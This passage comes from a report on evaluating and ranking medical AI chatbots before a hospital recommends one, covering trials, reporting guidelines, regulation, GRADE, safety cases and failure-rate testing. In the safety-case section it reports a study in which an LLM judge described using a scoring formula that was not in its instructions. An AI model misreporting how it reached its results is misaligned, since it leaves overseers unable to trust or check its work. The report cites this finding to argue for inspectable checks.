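Reported incidents are a poor basis for ranking two models, because the model with fewer reports may be safer or its mistakes may be harder to notice. Regularly grading a random sample of each model's answers avoids this problem, although it will miss the rarest harms.

### Are trials too slow?

The complaint that medical research cannot keep up with AI products applies even more to trials than to comparison studies. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* took nearly five months, from November 2023 to April 2024, to test 92 physicians with and without GPT-4, a model nobody choosing a product today would consider. Korom and colleagues note that OpenAI released stronger models after they ran their study.

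How much this matters depends on the question. Physicians in the GPT-4 trial scored higher with the model than without it, and two years later physicians in NOHARM did the same with GPT-5.4. The general finding still held with the newer model, but a finding that GPT-4 was slightly safer than a particular rival would have been worthless by then.

Researchers can also shorten trials by using a shared protocol. Several hospitals agree once on the cases, outcomes, grading and ethical approval, then add each new model as another group in the same trial. Penda's tool would suit this because it is designed to let researchers swap models without rebuilding the rest. The tool's main study period lasted only seven weeks.

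An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial partway through according to rules they set in advance. They might drop a model that is clearly causing more errors, or stop early once the result is clear. Each early look at the data raises the chance of a false positive unless they use a stricter threshold. If two models are equally safe, testing at the 0.05 level at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. Using a threshold of about 0.016 at each look brings that overall chance back to 5%.

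New models also need to be compared with models used during the same weeks. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, apparently because they learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. A model added to the trial later would be used by better-trained clinicians and would look safer than it was.

These methods save time on planning and on models that are clearly worse, but they help much less when two good models are close. If clinicians made treatment errors in 49% of visits with one model and 46% with another, researchers would need about 4,300 rated visits per model to detect the difference, before adjusting for each clinician contributing many visits. That is about 8,600 visits in total, while Penda's panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666. Detecting a difference in deaths or serious injuries would take far more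 visits, and developers may well release a new version before enough patients have been treated to compare the old ones.

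## What is required before a model is recommended

A hospital that wants to recommend one model over another can consult reporting guidelines, evaluation guidance and the law, but none of them requires proof that one model is safer than the other. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should put in a paper, evaluation guidance describes how to run a test, and the law determines which products a company may sell for medical use.

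### Reporting guidelines

In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) set out CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. They had reviewed 137 such studies and found fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries. Under CHART, researchers should state each chatbot's version, when and where they queried it, whether each prompt had its own chat session, how they chose the sample size, and whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading. They should also publish every answer, report any harmful ones and declare their conflicts of interest.

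A poor study can still comply with CHART, which Huo and colleagues describe as a reporting guideline and not a tool for judging quality. A team that let its graders see the chatbots' names only has to disclose it, and a team that tested 20 questions for lack of time can give that as its reason. Huo and colleagues noted that no tool existed for judging the quality of these studies.

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026) lists nine possible sources of bias in a study, grouped under questions, reference answers, model answers, evaluators and outcomes. Users rate each as low, high or unclear risk. In a pilot on 16 studies, pairs of physicians gave the same rating 86.1% of the time (kappa 0.70). They agreed least about how researchers had selected the models' answers (kappa 0.30). The developers moved conflicts of interest to a list of additional considerations, so the ratings do not cover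 them and a buyer has to judge them separately.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a broader checklist that covers medical uses from translation to diagnosis. It requires researchers to specify how they compared a model's performance with that of other models, humans or benchmarks, and to report the graders' qualifications and how closely the graders agreed. However, the items on protocols and registration apply only to tests in healthcare settings, so a team that compares chatbots on a public question set can follow the checklist without saying whether it planned its analysis in advance. Many studies don't meet even these requirements. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, found that researchers often left out details of the models and prompts.

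Two other guidelines cover studies in which a model's advice affects real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which is for small, early trials. Its 27 items concentrate on safety, usefulness, preparation for larger trials and human factors, meaning how the system and its users affect each other. CONSORT-AI is for reports of randomised trials and, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, covers how people and the AI interact, what skills users need and how researchers analysed errors. A trial can satisfy either guideline even if it compares the model only with care without AI, so compliance does not mean that anyone tested it against another model.

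### Evaluation guidance

NIST has published two drafts that describe how to run a test. One of them, AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, to record the settings, and to report the uncertainty in the results.

AI 200-2 is broader and is meant to cover real-world effects as well as performance. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft in August and invited comments until 6 October. An organisation follows four stages to build its own set of tests, which produce data on whatever it has decided to measure. Because each organisation sets its own objectives, two hospitals could both follow the framework and reach different verdicts on the same product.

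Both drafts are voluntary. A vendor that claims to have followed them has described only its method, so a buyer still needs to see the results.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The law exempts some software for health professionals if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

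Under 510(k), the FDA's most common route to market, a manufacturer must show that its device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on sale. But the manufacturer chooses the older device, which need not be the safest available or a competitor's current product. Clearance therefore does not show that a product is safer than another cleared product, or than one that needed no clearance.

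In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also uses intended purpose to decide whether a model is a medical device. A general-purpose language model is not normally one, but it can become one if a developer adapts or promotes it for medical use. The manufacturer must then show that the remaining risks are acceptable weighed against the benefits. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect on 16 June 2025, and that September the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

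The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to reduce risks to an acceptable level, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and allow for human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Medical devices must already meet the EU's medical device rules, under which a manufacturer weighs risks against benefits in light of the current state of the art.

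In all three systems, the manufacturer has to show that its product is acceptable for a stated use. A hospital should check that its own use matches the stated one, since a product approved to summarise records may have no evidence to support its advice on drug doses. The hospital then has to compare the approved products itself.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

Panels that write medical guidelines also have to turn imperfect studies into advice. Many use GRADE, a method that rates the certainty of a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Findings from randomised trials start at high, and those from observational studies usually start at low. The panel then lowers the rating, normally by one or two levels at a time, for serious problems of five kinds:

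- risk of bias, which means flaws in how researchers ran the study;
- inconsistency, when studies disagree for no clear reason;
- indirectness, when the cases, products or outcomes differ from those the decision concerns;
- imprecision, when there are too few cases or events;
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results are probably missing.

Suppose a hospital registers a plan, draws 100 questions at random from its own chat log and puts them to models A and B. Two of its doctors, who can see the models' names, grade the answers together. Both models give unsafe answers to 2 of the questions, only A does on 1 and only B does on 8, so A's unsafe-response rate is 3% and B's is 10%. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.039. Many hospitals would announce that A is safer.

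GRADE was designed for treatments and diagnostic tests, so choosing the starting level for a chatbot comparison requires judgement. Starting at high is reasonable here because the design is paired.

The panel would lower the rating one level for risk of bias, because the doctors knew which product they were grading and kept no separate grades. It would lower it another level for imprecision, because the p-value would have been 0.070 if the doctors had passed one of the eight answers on which only B failed. The panel would not lower the rating for inconsistency, which a single study cannot show, but it has no evidence that a second hospital would get the same result. The registered plan makes publication bias less of a concern than it would be with a vendor's unregistered test.

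The rating for indirectness depends on what the hospital wants to claim.

| Claim | Levels lost for indirectness | Final certainty |
|---|---|---|
| A gives fewer unsafe answers to this hospital's questions | 0 | Low |
| A gives fewer unsafe answers at a rural clinic | 1, for different patients and questions | Very low |
| Fewer patients come to harm if the hospital uses A | 2, because the study observed no patients | Very low |

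"Low" means that the true difference may differ substantially from the observed one. Blind, independent grading would raise the rating of the first claim to moderate, and several hundred more cases could raise it to high. Neither would do much to support the claim about patients, which needs evidence from people using the models.

GRADE panels also rate the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, which can be strong or conditional. When certainty is low, they usually make only a conditional recommendation, meaning that the right choice may differ between patients or institutions.

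### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Engineers who build railways and nuclear plants often have to produce a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The argument breaks one main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. A hospital might claim that a model can safely draft replies to patients because severe errors are rare, nurses catch most of those that occur, and urgent messages never reach the model. The hospital would need separate evidence for each of these claims, and a published ranking would help only with the claim that severe errors are rare.

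Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, apply this reasoning to language models that take over critical tasks, such as assessing patients before surgery. They treat safety as whether a model can be trusted with a given task in its context, not as a property of the model itself. In their view, the burden of proof moves to the points where a person or a machine checks the model's work, and whoever wants to use the model has to show that those checks will detect its errors or that the errors will not lead to harm.

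In their example, a patient once took bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. Anaesthetists routinely give high levels of oxygen, which could kill such a patient, and the warning may be hard to find in old records. The team built a demonstration in which one AI agent writes an anaesthetist's risk assessment and others write assessments as specialists. An LLM judge compares the assessments and scores their agreement out of 100. It allots 30 points for covering the specialist's risks, 30 for critical items, 20 for correctness, and 10 each for priorities and planned actions.

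Suppose the anaesthetist agent misses one critical risk that a specialist agent found. Under the team's rules, it can then earn at most 40% of the 30 points for critical items, or 12. If it covers 90% of the risks and gets full marks for the rest, its total is 27 + 12 + 40 = 79, which counts as "medium" agreement and makes a serious omission look tolerable. To prevent this, the design caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person for review.

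But if both agents miss the bleomycin, the judge finds no disagreement and could award 100. Clegg and colleagues also found that the formula the judge reported using for coverage was not in its instructions. They recommend doing such calculations in ordinary software that people can inspect. The team published no figures on how often the system caught errors, so the demonstration does not show whether this kind of check works in practice. It shows why a hospital should test its checks with planted errors, including some that are hard to find in the record, before relying on them.

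### Failure rates and test counts

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), for how often such a system may fail. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, each band limits the probability of a dangerous failure when the equipment is needed. The table shows how many failure-free tests would give 95% confidence that the true probability is below each band's upper limit, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

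| Band | Probability of dangerous failure per use | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number for SIL 2 from 299 to 473.

The standard's other set of bands limits dangerous failures per hour, which is a closer match for a hospital chatbot because it works all day. Even the least demanding of these bands allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. A service that handles 3,000 questions a week would answer more than five million in that time.

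The counts are also valid only if the questions are a random sample of real ones, the results are independent, the grading is perfect and the product stays the same. Graders who wrongly flag 5% of safe answers would raise about 15 false alarms in 299, so a team would need a reliable way to recheck every flag. If graders missed a fifth of unsafe answers, the team would need 373 tests instead of 299. The team would also have to repeat the tests after a major update.

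IEC 61508 sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and check a system, in addition to test counts, because a software fault can cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Some of these methods are hard to apply to a language model, since nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and engineers cannot trace an answer to a written requirement.

A hospital can instead rely partly on simpler safeguards. Suppose a model gives severely unsafe answers less than 1% of the time and a separate check misses less than 1% of those. If the two fail independently, fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers will be severely unsafe and reach a patient. The hospital could test the model on 299 ordinary questions and the check on 299 answers known to be unsafe, rather than test the whole system on about 30,000 questions. But failures are often not independent, as the bleomycin example shows. A fixed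 limit on drug doses, or a rule that sends every mention of chest pain to a clinician, is less likely than a second language model to fail in the same cases as the first.

### A decision procedure

These methods can be combined into four steps:

1. Set an absolute floor, the worst rate of severe errors the institution will accept for this use, and reject any product that has not been shown to meet it.
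2. Compare the remaining products on one outcome named in advance.
3. Estimate the expected harm from each, taking account of severity and the volume of use.
4. Consider whether mistakes can be reversed and who will catch them.

The floor comes first because a product can win a comparison and still be too dangerous to use. Expected harm can be written as

H = N × Σ r_s m_s w_s

where N is the number of uses, r_s is the rate of unsafe answers of severity s, m_s is the share of those that reviewers miss, and w_s is the weight for that severity.

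Suppose a hospital wants a tool to draft replies to non-urgent messages, and a nurse will check each reply before sending it. The hospital tests three products on 1,000 of its own messages. Its floor is 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of drafts are severely unsafe. For a chatbot that answered patients directly, it would want a much lower limit. The hospital weights minor, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24, as in NOHARM.

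| Product | Minor | Moderate | Severe | All unsafe drafts | Upper bound for severe errors | Weighted harm per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 4 | 52 | 0.9% | 200 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 1.4% | 276 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 14 | 20 | 2.2% | 349 |

C had the fewest unsafe drafts but did not meet the minimum requirement. Of the other two, A made half as many severe errors as B, and severe errors were the outcome the hospital had named in advance. That difference could easily be due to chance, because McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of at least 0.125 regardless of how many cases both models got severely wrong.

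A also has the lower weighted harm, although it has more unsafe drafts in total. Its weighted harm stays lower as long as the hospital counts one severe error as worse than five minor ones, which seems a safe assumption. With 3,000 messages a week, the hospital should expect about 12 severely unsafe drafts from A and 24 from B. With 30 messages a week, it should expect one from A about every eight weeks. A is the better product at either volume, but whether the hospital can accept either product may depend on the volume.

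Nurses' review could reverse the ranking if B's severe errors were much easier to catch. The hospital could test this by planting known errors from each product among the drafts. It should also consider what happens when nurses miss an error, because staff can often call a patient back about a wrong appointment date but can't always do so in time about a wrong dose. To keep the purchase reversible, the hospital should sign a short contract and have a fallback in case it has to switch the product off.

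On this evidence, the hospital could reasonably choose A for the time being. It could not claim to have proved that A is safer.

### Matching the recommendation to the evidence

The next table combines the evidence and methods discussed so far, and no regulator or guideline has adopted its levels. Each row gives the minimum evidence needed for the recommendation. Every positive recommendation also assumes that the tested product is fully documented and that conflicts of interest are declared.

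| Recommendation | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Do not use A for this task | Repeated serious errors in a small set of realistic cases, confirmed by a second expert |
| Try A under supervision | A local test that meets the floor for severe errors, a person who checks every output, and a way to stop |
| Prefer A to B here for now | The above for both products, plus a paired, blind comparison on local cases that favours A on an outcome named in advance |
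| A is safer than B for this task here | A random local sample large enough for the expected difference, independent graders, a registered plan, and a confidence interval that excludes no difference |
| B can replace A here | A test that meets the floor, and a non-inferiority result with a margin set in advance |
| A is safer than B at institutions like these | The same result at several varied sites, including at least one team with no stake in A |
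| Patients come to less harm with A than with B | A trial that randomly assigns users to A or B and records what happens to patients |

The supervised trial in the second row does not require comparing the model with another. Many institutions could start with this trial and use it to collect cases for a later comparison.

### People already use unassessed tools

While a hospital waits for a study that meets a high evidence standard, its staff and patients may use whatever chatbot is on their phones. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt and was recommended sodium bromide. Weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. Ruani wants enforceable safety standards as rigorous as those for medicines, and points out that the public already relies on general-purpose chatbots for health questions. This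 reliance makes evaluation urgent, but it also means that withholding advice until the evidence is perfect leaves people without guidance.

An organization can estimate the harm from waiting. Suppose its staff ask 3,000 questions a week of various chatbots that give unsafe answers 8% of the time, and a small study suggests that A's rate is 5%. If the study is right, delaying the switch to A by six months would lead to about 2,340 more unsafe answers. Even if there were a one-in-four chance that A was 3 percentage points worse than the current mix, switching immediately would still prevent about 1,170 unsafe answers on average.

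This calculation assumes that a recommendation changes only which tool people use. The recommendation may also lead them to use AI more and check it less. If use doubled to 6,000 questions a week, A would give 300 unsafe answers, compared with 240 from the current mix. Some of the extra questions might otherwise have gone to a worse source, such as an unreliable website, but others might have gone to a colleague.

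The objection is therefore a good reason to recommend a model early, but not to overstate the evidence for it. A provisional recommendation can state the task, version, dates and counts, and have an expiry date. Some researchers already limit their claims this way. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* restricts its findings to what public chatbots produced during a defined period and cautions against reading them as permanent rankings or as evidence of patient outcomes.

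The hospital with three products might write:

> The hospital provisionally prefers product A, version 3.2, to product B, version 7, for drafting replies to non-urgent messages from adult patients. A nurse must check every draft before sending it. In a test on 1,000 of the hospital's messages between 7 and 18 September 2026, A made 4 severe errors and B made 8. This difference may be due to chance. The test did not measure harm to patients. The hospital does not allow A to be used for emergencies, children or drug doses. This recommendation ends on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model.

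Staff can act on this wording immediately, and readers at other hospitals can see why it may not apply to them. The expiry date also means the hospital must test again, and it can then use the errors its nurses have recorded to choose harder cases.
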